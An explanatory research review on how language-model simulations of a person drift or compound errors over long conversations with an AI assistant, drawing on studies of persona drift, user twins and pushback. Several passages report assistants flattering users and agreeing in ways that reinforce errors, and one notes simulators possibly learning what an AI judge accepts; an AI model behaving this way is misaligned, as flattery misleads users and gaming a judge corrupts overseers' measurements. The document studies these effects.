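Under contraction, old errors fade, but a simulator can still settle in the wrong place if it keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. Suppose the real woman's leaning towards leaving stays at 8, while the simulator moves it 1% of the way towards a neutral 5 at every turn. Given her real history, the simulator is off by only 0.03 points each time. In a rollout, the gap is 1.9 points after 100 turns and 2.98 after 500, and it levels off at 3. This is the same equation with g at 0.99 and b at 0.03.

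A test for instability would miss this error because it only compares simulated runs with each other. If one run starts at 8 and another at 9, they are less than 0.01 points apart after 500 turns, so the simulation looks extremely stable. Both runs are still wrong by almost 3 points, and detecting that requires comparing them with the real woman.

Taillandier and colleagues also suggest tracking how much the variation among simulated people shrinks. Their index is one minus the ratio of current to starting variance, so it reaches 1 when everybody has become identical. The index would be a useful warning, but real people sometimes converge too, so researchers need real data to judge how much convergence is too much.

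Engineers sometimes build stability into a model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to keep predictions from growing out of control in long rollouts, and reports that this greatly reduces compounding error. The reasoning is that the error can be no larger than the size of the prediction plus the size of the true state, but a prediction well within that limit can still be in the wrong place.

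Whether a language model's output settles can depend on its instructions. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave a model its own output as the next input. The text settled around a stable meaning when the model was told to paraphrase, but kept changing without settling when the same model was told to negate. A persona is also an instruction, so a model's responses might settle when it plays one person and keep changing when it plays another.

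### Attractors in conversations between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied where conversations between two language models, like those between the simulated woman and the assistant, end up. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the average for the topic and compared the final replies.

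Debates between copies of a model began in a shared region and moved towards one typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. The same pattern appeared when both copies were neutral discussants, and when the researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds. They also cite a separation score above 1 for every model as evidence that the regions are distinct. This is weak evidence, because the formula would give 2 even if two models' final replies were spread over exactly the same region, and four of the eight listed scores are below 2.

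When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the same models' final replies when each debated itself. Across the 17 pairs, the change ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1.3% further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. GPT-4.1 nano moved on average about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku only 27%. All the models also moved a long way in other directions, so the result wasn't a simple average of the two models' usual endpoints.

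Ko and Geiping also had the models rate their own stance from 1 to 5 after each turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they had to argue, which looks a lot like contraction, but Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

If the model playing the woman is easily influenced, some of her apparent change of mind may just be the model adopting the assistant's habits. But these debates had only 20 turns, and the models were arguing a side, not representing a person's life. There was also no comparison with human debaters, who influence each other too.

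Individual messages may not reveal such problems, as in the earlier example of the simulated resignation letter. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the true state of various tasks with the state implied by language-model agents' actions. Agents often kept taking valid actions after their overall picture of the task had become wrong. Errors clustered but stayed bounded, and in simulated household tasks the agents weren't strongly trapped in wrong beliefs.

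### Does a person damp errors or magnify them?

No one seems to have measured g for a person's beliefs over months of talking to an AI, so what follows is an argument supported by evidence from related questions.

Changes in mood probably fade over time. In *What happens at night?*, Lücke, Scott and colleagues (2025) asked 254 people in the Bronx about their feelings five times a day, for up to three 14-day periods. After an average of 2.6 hours, about 28% of a change in negative mood and 36% of a change in positive mood remained. If the woman spreads her 20 messages over 16 waking hours, g is roughly 0.7 per message, low enough for most errors about her mood to disappear within a day.

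But g isn't constant even for moods. About 19% was left after the average overnight interval of 13.7 hours, when less than 1% would have been left if fading had continued at the daytime rate. Carry-over was also stronger when people had just been preoccupied with worries, as someone thinking about leaving her job could easily be.

Habits and stable values should also damp errors. Suppose the simulator mistakenly gives the woman an outburst on day 12. If she has always avoided open conflict, one outburst would be unlikely to make her confrontational, so a good simulator would have her return to her usual manner. Outside constraints should have the same effect, since someone who needs her salary for the mortgage has a reason to pull back each time she comes close to leaving her job.

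One-off decisions are different, because a small push can have a large and lasting effect on someone who is nearly undecided. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) invited people who were struggling with a choice, such as whether to quit their job, to toss a virtual coin. On important questions, 56% of the people who answered a survey two months later had done what the coin indicated, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. In that survey, people whose coin recommended a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to have made one. After six months, the share who had followed the coin was still 55.8%.

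Levitt regards the effect as an upper limit because the participants were unusually willing to let a coin decide, and those who obeyed it may have been more likely to reply. But if a coin toss can affect whether some people quit their jobs, one badly predicted message at the wrong moment could plausibly determine whether a simulated person quits. If the simulated person quits and the real one doesn't, the gap between them may keep growing, because the simulated person now has a different job and different colleagues.

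Some beliefs may magnify errors even when no single decision does. Suppose the simulator makes the woman slightly too suspicious of her manager. She reads an ordinary email as a slight and describes it to the assistant that way. The assistant sympathizes, which confirms her view and makes the next email look worse to her. Even if g were only slightly above 1, the simulated 90 days would end up very different from the real ones.

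Interaction with the assistant can also make errors grow when neither side's errors would grow alone. Song and Cai's analysis of graph world models covers two errors that affect each other. Suppose errors in the woman's leaning and in the assistant's impression of it would each shrink by 10% a turn on their own, but every turn each also adds a fifth of its size to the other. Their combined error then grows by 10% a turn. An assistant that readily agrees with people seems especially likely to produce this kind of feedback.

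So a person probably doesn't have a single g. The woman's mood and manner might be predictable with little error for all 90 days, while her decision depends on a few moments when she could easily have chosen differently.

### Right outcomes from wrong paths

Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, tested how well long rollouts predict the total score in a task where a cart balances a pole. They trained a model on 20,000 steps of random behaviour, in which the pole fell after about 22 steps on average, and then ran 1,000-step rollouts.

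When the actions were fixed in advance, the simulated path moved steadily away from the real one, and no model stayed close for hundreds of steps. When a controller chose each action in response to the simulated state, the path stayed close for every model except the least trained one. With such controllers, the estimated total score had a typical error of 3.9 out of a maximum of about 100, compared with 26.1 for a standard method that estimates the score without simulating. The good estimates therefore came from rollouts whose paths were also fairly accurate.

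The pole would fall on its own, but the controller damps errors by pushing back against every tilt, including tilts that exist only because of the model's errors. The assistant plays the same role in the woman's conversation, since it reads each simulated message before replying. If it steers everyone towards speaking to their manager before deciding, the real woman and a poor simulation of her might reach the same conclusion, and the prediction would be right mainly because of the assistant. An assistant that goes along with whatever she says would not correct the simulation's errors.

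An outcome can also be right when the path really is wrong. This is clearest when many paths lead to the same outcome, as with the spinning object that comes to rest. If the woman can't afford to leave this year, she will stay, whatever the simulator gets wrong about her manager. Errors can also cancel when the outcome is an average, such as how often people in her position mention stress.

A coarse outcome also leaves some room for error. In the example of the pull towards neutral, the simulated leaning after 100 turns is 6.1 instead of 8, which is still on the side of leaving. After 500 turns it is 5.02, which is still on that side, but almost any further error could reverse it. But if the outcome depends on one conversation on one evening, the simulation has to get that conversation right.

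*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues for keeping errors bounded, calibrated and compatible with the decision at hand, rather than only lowering one-step error. A researcher could check part of this by changing some of the woman's early messages and seeing whether the simulated conclusion changes. If it doesn't, her circumstances may lead to that conclusion, or the model may produce it for almost anyone. To tell which, the researcher would need to know what real people in her position decided.

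## How do language models drift while playing a person?

A language model playing the woman may sound like her on day 1 and like somebody else by day 4. This gradual departure from the character in its instructions is called persona drift. Kenneth Li, Tianle Liu and colleagues measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). According to the summary of that work in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), models drifted significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. The woman sends 20 messages a day, so she would get through eight rounds by the afternoon of day 1.

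Those models are old now, but newer ones drift too. Researchers have proposed several causes, which need different remedies, and some experiments can partly distinguish between them.

### The description loses weight

A transformer computes each new token from a weighted mix of the text before it. These weights, called attention, add up to 1. The persona description stays the same length while the transcript grows, so its share of the attention tends to shrink. Suppose the description has m tokens, the transcript has n, and each token of the description gets w times as much attention as a token of the transcript. The description's share is then

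wm/(wm + n).

Li, Liu and colleagues hypothesised that models drift because of "attention decay", in which the description of the person gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Suppose the description is 300 tokens long, each of its tokens gets 10 times the attention of a message token, and the conversation adds 40 messages of 50 tokens a day. The description's share is then 60% after the first day and 1.6% after 90 days. Real models have many layers of attention and can learn to favour instructions, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

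In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared what models report about the character they are playing with how they behave. They had seven models play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, each describing a workday to a neutral partner over 18 turns. At three points, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire in character, and three language models rated the symptoms visible in the conversation so far. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

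| Persona and measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High, observed | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate, self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate, observed | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

At turn 18 the models could still describe the character correctly when asked, but they showed less of it in ordinary conversation. This suggests that they could still access the description but it influenced them less. The decline varied a lot between models. For the high-symptom persona, GPT 5.1 lost 5.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.6.

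Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention less worrying explanations. The conversation may have moved on to topics where symptoms rarely come up, the neutral partner gave the character few reasons to show them, and the raters may have averaged over more and more text. Leins and colleagues, an overlapping team, addressed the last explanation by rating each block of four messages separately. They had four newer models play a student with moderate or high ADHD symptoms. In the 200 conversations without intervention, the rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 over 28 messages, 14 of them the student's.

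Their fitted trend implies that about 8 of those 20 points disappeared between the first two blocks. That could be drift, but a real student might also list their difficulties when a friend first asks about school and then change the subject. Neither study included conversations with real people for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the decline is error.

The best evidence that the description loses influence comes from Leins and colleagues, who slowed the later decline by 35–38% by reinserting the full persona at intervals. A two-sentence reminder that only referred back to the persona slowed it by 22–27%. But on a fixed schedule, reinserting the persona raised the next block's rating by only 0.8 points on average, so it mostly stopped the decline without reversing it. This may be partly because the inserted text was in the model's context for only one of the two replies in that block,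 and partly because the transcript by then contained many messages from a student with milder symptoms.

### The model copies its own slips

Language models learn to continue text in the most likely way. If the simulated woman has been oddly cheerful for a week, the most likely continuation is more cheerfulness. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this effect on a task where mistakes are easy to count. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn, it receives a word and has to add that word's number to a running total.

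Researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and checked its addition at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy also fell when errors were planted. The length of the history can't explain the drop, because accuracy was always measured at the same turn.

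Teacher-forced tests therefore measure the simulator under the best conditions. In a rollout, the error per turn can rise as mistakes accumulate.

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reason before answering were an exception, unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A simulator can't ignore its earlier output in the same way, because it needs that output to keep the person's story consistent. If a simulated person mentioned six months' savings on day 3, she should still have them on day 60 unless she has spent them. But when the simulator relies on its earlier output, it also preserves the mistakes in it. Reasoning might still help it recognise an out-of-character message, though a task that involves adding up numbers doesn't test this.

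### Assistant training pulls the character back

Companies train chat models to be helpful, clear and agreeable, but people asking for help are often none of these. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single turn.

*Flipping the Dialogue* introduces UserLM-8b, a user model built from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had not had assistant training. The researchers trained it on 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with the roles reversed. The model also receives a short summary of what the person wants.

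In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A user who needs help shouldn't then answer the question. UserLM-8b stayed in role 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o prompted to play a user. In another test, the assistant suggested changing the subject, and UserLM-8b kept to its original question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b was also much better at recognising when a real user had ended the conversation. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths problems when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

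Two other results suggest that assistant training is a cause of drift. User models built from a base model predicted real messages better than those built from a model already trained as an assistant. GPT-4o mini kept to the user's role in 80% of tests, about twice as often as the more capable GPT-4o.

However, the role test covers only the user's second message, so it shows that the pull towards the assistant's role exists almost from the start, but not whether it gets stronger over time. UserLM-8b also imitates the general public, so it has no particular knowledge of the woman. Its training examples were at most 2,048 tokens long, which is about one day of her conversation at 50 tokens per message.

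In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character inside three open models. They had each model play up to 275 roles and recorded its internal activity. This activity varied mainly with how closely the role resembled an assistant, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to adopt a role completely and no longer identify as an AI.

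But Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models to this default only loosely. Emotional conversations, for example, can pull a model away from it. Their models were acting as assistants, so this result applies to the assistant the woman is talking to. If the simulator makes her calmer than she really is, the assistant may stay closer to its default than it would with the real woman.

### Who is speaking?

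Sometimes a simulated user takes over the assistant's role. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with a problem and another play the person responding. In one conversation, a client who was overwhelmed by financial planning asked the responder in their second message, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Human annotators found this role-swapping, called echoing, in 9% to 82% of ordinary conversations, depending on the pair of models.

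Much of the echoing seems to have had a fairly mundane cause. Chat models expect a transcript that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. When two models share one transcript, those labels can be wrong from one model's point of view. Luo and Laban gave each model its own copy, which marked every message as its own or its partner's. The annotators then found no echoing at all, although the models themselves were unchanged. So even if assistant training makes a model inclined to give advice, clear labels were enough to stop it from swapping roles in these tests. (A language model acting as judge still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, which is a reason to be careful with drift studies that use only such judges.)

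Luo and Laban also measured drift with probe questions. They asked the client what values guided their decisions, how they coped with stress and what motivated them, once before the conversation and again at set points during it. The later questions went to a separate copy of the client, so the answers never entered the conversation. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated

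drift = 1 − cos(original answer, later answer),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The score is 0 when they point in the same direction.

With ordinary transcripts of up to 20 messages, the answers gradually moved away from the originals. Relabelling reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, and for DeepSeek it made no reliable difference to the answers about motivation. Wrong labels therefore explain the echoing much better than they explain the rest of the drift.

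### Old facts drop out

Software that drops old messages can lose facts about the woman within a day. At 50 tokens per message, her 90 days come to about 180,000 tokens. If the simulator receives only the most recent 1,024 tokens, it has about ten turns, or half a day of conversation. Suppose she says on day 3 that her mother depends on her salary. By day 4 the simulator no longer has that fact, unless the software copied it into her profile or a summary. It could then have her resign without mentioning her mother, even if it plays her temperament perfectly.

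Models can also fail to use facts that are still in the prompt. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives some evidence of this. Even with error-free histories, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, although the dictionary was still in the prompt. The largest models were nearly perfect under the same conditions, so copying earlier mistakes looks like a bigger problem for them than forgetting, at least over 100 turns. But simulating a person can require noticing on day 60 that a passing remark from day 3 has become important, which is harder than looking up a number in a dictionary.

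Leins and colleagues also cite Yan and colleagues (2024), who found that models gradually forget constraints the user has set and return to their default behaviour. The same pattern could also appear if the models retained the constraints but gave them less weight.

### Personas and decisions

The woman eventually has to make a decision, so it matters whether a persona also affects choices. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models play an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor over 102 trading days. Each day the model saw news and prices for Apple or Tesla and chose to buy, hold or sell. They ran every combination five times.

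In all 24 comparisons, the models made different choices with a simple persona prompt than without a persona. But the personas often failed to produce sensible behaviour. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an overconfident investor trading Tesla stock, it bought on every day of every run. With the same persona and stock, GPT-5.4 mini's results varied widely between runs that had identical instructions and news. Its final returns averaged −4%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

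The loss-averse investor was supposed to hold more often after a loss than after a gain. The persona didn't significantly strengthen this tendency in any of the eight pairs of model and stock. The models could adopt a general preference for some action, but they didn't reliably adopt a reaction to what had just happened.

The fading influence of the persona description can't explain these failures, because the model received the description again every day, along with a short account summary instead of a growing transcript. The main results compare repeated runs rather than early and late days, so they provide little evidence about drift over time. But they do show that a simulated person can be completely stable and still be a caricature. For example, if the woman's profile describes her as cautious, a simulator might have her answer every suggestion by saying she would rather wait. The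 simulation would never drift, but it would be wrong on the day she finally acts.

### Agreeing with oneself

Consistency can mean several things, and Abdulhai and colleagues define three separate scores. In each one, a language model acts as judge and decides whether two pieces of text are consistent:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the character's lines that fit the persona description.
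- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, after the first, that fit with every earlier line by the same character.
- Q&A consistency uses a set of questions about the persona. After each turn, the judge compares the answers implied by the conversation so far with the answers implied by the description, and the score is the share that match.

A simulator can do very well on one of the first two scores and very badly on the other. If the woman's profile says that she avoids conflict, but the simulator makes her confrontational from her first message onward, her line-to-line score could be perfect while her prompt-to-line score is terrible. Or suppose the profile doesn't mention children, and she talks about her daughter on day 5 but says on day 20 that she has no children. Both lines fit the profile, so only the line-to-line score would reflect the contradiction. Neither score depends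 on whether the real woman has a daughter.

Line-to-line consistency also gets harder to measure as the conversation grows. The judge must compare the woman's last message with 1,799 earlier ones. If it wrongly flags a contradiction in one of every 1,000 comparisons, and these errors are independent, it has an 83% chance of marking a consistent last message as inconsistent. A falling score over 90 days could therefore come from the judge's errors rather than from drift.

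Abdulhai and colleagues used their scores as rewards to train a simulated patient, student and chat partner, and report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. That is a large improvement, especially since the original prompts already reminded the models to stay in character. But they evaluated the trained models with the prompt-to-line score, again using a language model as judge. They checked their scores against human judgements, but some of the improvement could come from the models learning what the judge accepts. A simulator could also raise its line-to-line score by having the woman say very little about herself.

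### Characters that became easier to recognise

Longer runs don't always weaken a persona. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained models on the recorded words of real people in court hearings, school board meetings and district council sessions, then used the models to simulate whole meetings. One kind of classifier decided whether a simulated line could pass as the real speaker's, and another picked the most likely speaker from everyone in the group.

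From the first 10% of each meeting to the last 10%, the share of lines that passed as the real speaker's rose by 2 to 14 percentage points in all six versions trained on the speakers' words. In the second test, the share of lines attributed to the right speaker rose in three of these versions and fell in three, with changes from −9 to +10 points, some of them smaller than their standard errors. This share fell in five of the six versions that had only a prompt, by as much as 18 points.

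Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the trained models improved because they had learned to continue conversations already under way, so the later parts of a meeting were more like their training data. This is good evidence that drift isn't inevitable, and that a person's own words may keep a model in character better than a description does. However, the models were given only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so the transcript could never get much longer than the persona prompt, and old mistakes soon dropped out of the context. Even for the best version, only a third of the lines were attributed to the right speaker.

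Sounding more like the speaker also didn't guarantee more coherent decisions. Merrill and Srivastava checked whether simulated speakers voted in line with what they had argued. In versions that labelled each utterance with its purpose, such as proposing a motion, training on real speech made votes match arguments less often for all three model families. In versions without labels, the match improved for two of the three. A simulator of the woman could likewise pick up her phrasing and humour but have her resign after weeks of arguing for staying.

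### A person also changes

All of these studies compare the simulated person with something fixed, such as a written description, her earlier lines, her answers before the conversation or a sample of old speech. They also cover little time. The simulated student in the experiment by Leins and colleagues wrote 14 messages, fewer than the woman sends in a day.

Over 90 days, she may change in ways that a good simulation should reproduce. She might care mostly about her salary on day 1 and her free time on day 60. If the simulator reproduced this change, its answer to Luo and Laban's question about motivation would differ from the original, and their measure would count that as drift.

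Suppose her real leaning towards leaving falls from 8 to 4 over the 90 days. One simulator keeps her at 8, as in her profile, and another lets her slide to 5. The first hasn't drifted from day 1, but it is wrong about the real woman on day 90 by 4 points. The second has drifted by 3 points but is wrong by only 1. It may be closer by luck, if it was only sliding towards the model's neutral default.

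## Do simulated people react to an assistant as real people do?

A simulator can avoid persona drift and still respond wrongly to what the assistant says. It might play the woman as thoughtful and dry for all 90 days but have her give in whenever the assistant disagrees, even though the real woman would argue. To detect this, researchers need to compare real and simulated people who talk to the same assistants. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made an unusually close comparison by giving each participant a simulated twin.

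### 530 people and their twins

In 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbot replies for a dataset called PRISM. They also described themselves, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four language models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model, and the second was the same model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The third had extra training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the fourth had extra training that took account of the participant's own ratings.

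Each participant had four conversations, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They spent at least two minutes on each conversation, which came to about five turns, and then ranked the four.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using their PRISM profile. In one version, it read the participant's four real transcripts and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

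Kirk and colleagues estimated an overall popularity score for each model from all the rankings. The correlation between the human and simulated scores (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.99 when the twins read real transcripts and 0.98 when they held their own conversations. However, each correlation is based on only four points, and the twins that read the real transcripts put the two most popular models in the wrong order.

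For individuals, the main measure was Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs, and tau is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6.

It is 1 if the twin and the participant give identical rankings, 0 on average if the twin guesses, and −1 if the rankings are exactly reversed.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
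|---|---|---|---|
| Twin reads the real transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Twin holds its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Participant's own scores | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The third row is the self-consistency ceiling, which measures how well each participant's ranking of the conversations matched the order implied by their own 0 to 100 scores. Participants ranked and scored the same transcripts in one sitting. They would probably agree with themselves less a month later, so 0.57 may be too high a target for a prediction.

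Simulated people can match real people well overall but still predict individuals poorly, as with TRACER's simulated customers. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that participants ranked the most popular model first in roughly a third of rounds. Always guessing that model would therefore have identified a participant's favourite about as often as the twins that held their own conversations did.

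### Why did the twins' own conversations make things worse?

The fall in tau from 0.22 to 0.11 is consistent with compounding error. A twin that holds its own conversations has to judge a history it partly made up, instead of the real transcripts. These histories were quite different from the real ones. The twins tended to discuss universal basic income and remote work, while only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. The assistants also gave the twins more flattering and more opinionated replies than they gave people.

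Kirk and colleagues also tried starting the twin's conversations with the participant's real first message. The results were about the same, so the choice of opening topic probably wasn't the main problem.

But the drop could also come from the twins' tendency to prefer whichever transcript came first. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first transcript best in 44.9% of rounds and the last in 7.2%. For twins that read real transcripts, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%, while people slightly preferred the last position. The researchers shuffled the order, so a choice based only on position carries no information about the participant.

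A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Choices that ignore position should fall on the last transcript a quarter of the time. If only 15.0% of all choices fell there, at most 60% of choices can have ignored position. With 7.2%, the limit is 29%. The share of informative choices may therefore have halved, and tau halved too, so position bias could explain the whole drop. (The bias might itself be a symptom of the twins' conversations, if these were so alike that the twin had little else to go on.)

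It's also unclear how well a perfect twin would do. If a participant held the same four conversations again, the assistants would give different replies, and she might rank them differently. A better test of compounding would be to run the twins for 2, 5 and 20 turns and check whether their agreement with people falls steadily.

### Flattery, turn by turn

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether users and assistants influence each other during a conversation. A language model scored each message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy. The researchers then used regressions to predict each side's score from its own previous score and the other side's previous score. For the user, ignoring the adjustments for differences between people and conversations, this is

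uₜ = c + k · uₜ₋₁ + m · aₜ₋₁,

where u is the user's score, a is the assistant's, and m is the influence of the assistant on the user. A second equation gives the influence of the user on the assistant. They did the same for relationship-seeking, meaning treating the other side as a friend.

| Influence on the next turn | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's flattery on the user's | 0.057 | 0.057 |
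| User's flattery on the assistant's | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Assistant's relationship-seeking on the user's | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| User's relationship-seeking on the assistant's | 0.139 | −0.084 |

With real users, flattery on each side predicted more flattery from the other, but the effect was weak. An extra point from the user predicted 0.151 points more from the assistant, and each extra point from the assistant predicted 0.057 points more from the user. An extra point from the user therefore led back to only about 0.009 points more from the user. If each side otherwise carried over half of its flattery from one turn to the next, this loop would raise the combined carry-over to about 0.59 per turn, so an increase in flattery would still fade.

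When simulated users became more flattering, the assistant became less so, the reverse of what happened with real users. The same four models served as assistants in both cases, so the difference must come from what the simulated users wrote. Real users hardly flattered the assistants, averaging 1.18, while simulated users averaged 3.41. Perhaps an assistant becomes warmer when a user is mildly warm but more restrained when a user gushes. The regressions can't confirm this, because they only show which scores tend to follow which.

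The twins' own reaction to flattery was about as strong as real people's, although their general level was far too high. They did worse on relationship-seeking, where they started friendlier than people and hardly changed in response to the assistant. If an assistant gradually became warmer over the 90 days, the real woman might warm to it a little, but a simulator like this would make her friendly throughout.

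### Effect fidelity

Effect fidelity is how well a simulator reproduces the change in a person's behaviour when the assistant behaves differently. Suppose the woman disputes 10% of the assistant's messages when it is gentle and 30% when it is blunt. A simulator that has her dispute 20% in both cases could match her average behaviour, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between a gentle assistant and a blunt one.

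Outside chat, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested how closely accuracy in predicting people's answers is related to accuracy in estimating the effects of interventions. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries answered questions about climate change, most of them after one of 11 short interventions meant to change their views or behaviour. Three fairly old language models predicted each person's answers. Their average error was only 1.07 times that of two simple regressions, but their error on the effects of the interventions was 2.1 times that of the regressions.

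The regressions had an advantage because they were trained on the survey data. But the models' errors on answers were only weakly related to their errors on effects, with a correlation of 0.10 across countries. When Li and Ji added examples of similar people to the prompt, the predicted answers improved, but the predicted effects got worse in 8 of 9 cases.

### Disagreeing with the assistant

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured effect fidelity in real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected moments when the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and compared the user's next message with what a simulator wrote after the same history. A language model then classified each message by whether the real or simulated user pushed back, either by doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said or by insisting on their own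 view.

| Who replies | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain. Sonnet and Opus came closer than Luna to the real difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements, but they pushed back at least twice as often as real users in both situations. Showing Luna real users' reactions to similar messages brought its overall pushback rate closer to theirs, but it still didn't distinguish between challenges and endorsements.

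Luna's behaviour depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When another language model judged the assistant's position correct, Luna pushed back on 21% of challenges and 16% of endorsements. When the model judged the position incorrect, Luna pushed back on 49% of challenges and 58% of endorsements. Real users' pushback rates changed much less. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from the outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

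That might make Luna decent at checking facts, but whether the woman should leave her job isn't a factual question. It's hard to guess what Luna would have her say if the assistant told her to stay.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. After challenges, about a fifth of Luna's messages said something like "I meant…". An AI checked 40 of these and found that about half were insisting on the original point. Counting those as pushback shrinks the shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8. Of two other AI judges, one also found that Luna reacted less than people did, but the other found almost no gap. Huang also chose unusually clear challenges and couldn't control which users received one.

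### Customers who lose interest

In Chen's sales conversations, the simulator showed half as much resistance as the real people who never bought. The conversations came from a Chinese matchmaking service, where parents were deciding whether to spend real money on finding a partner for their adult child. Chen scored each message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (about to buy). The simulator's messages scored 0.40 points too high for parents who never paid and 0.09 points too high for those who did.

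The same language model rated the real and simulated messages. Because the test was teacher-forced, the simulator's earlier mistakes or a different sales pitch can't explain the gap. But the test can't show whether a simulated parent who is slightly too interested would become much too interested over 20 turns, or would eventually pay. Chen also tested only points where the real parent had written something, so despite its title, the paper doesn't measure whether simulated customers leave at the right moment.

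Chen puts most weight on the difference between buyers and non-buyers. This seems to me to misread the test, because even a perfect simulator would show such a difference.

Suppose half of the parents with a given history write "busy" and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and do pay. A simulator given only this history should produce each reply half the time. Its simulated parents would seem too keen compared with the real non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the real buyers, even though its probabilities were exactly right.

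This changes the meaning of one of Chen's results. When the prompt included a warning that the parent might be uninterested or impatient, the simulator was 0.10 points too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 points too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. But the average error fell from 0.24 points to −0.04, and the remaining pattern is roughly what a good simulator with limited information would produce.

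The reactions to particular sales tactics are stronger evidence of a problem. After a pitch, real parents weighed up the offer in 45% of replies and simulated parents in 75%. After a neutral question, the figures were 4% and 5%. This simulator overreacted to a pitch, whereas Luna underreacted to a challenge. A company that trained a sales assistant with this simulator would reward pitching too much.

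### Whole tasks and an unhelpful assistant

Two studies used real people in place of the simulated users in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

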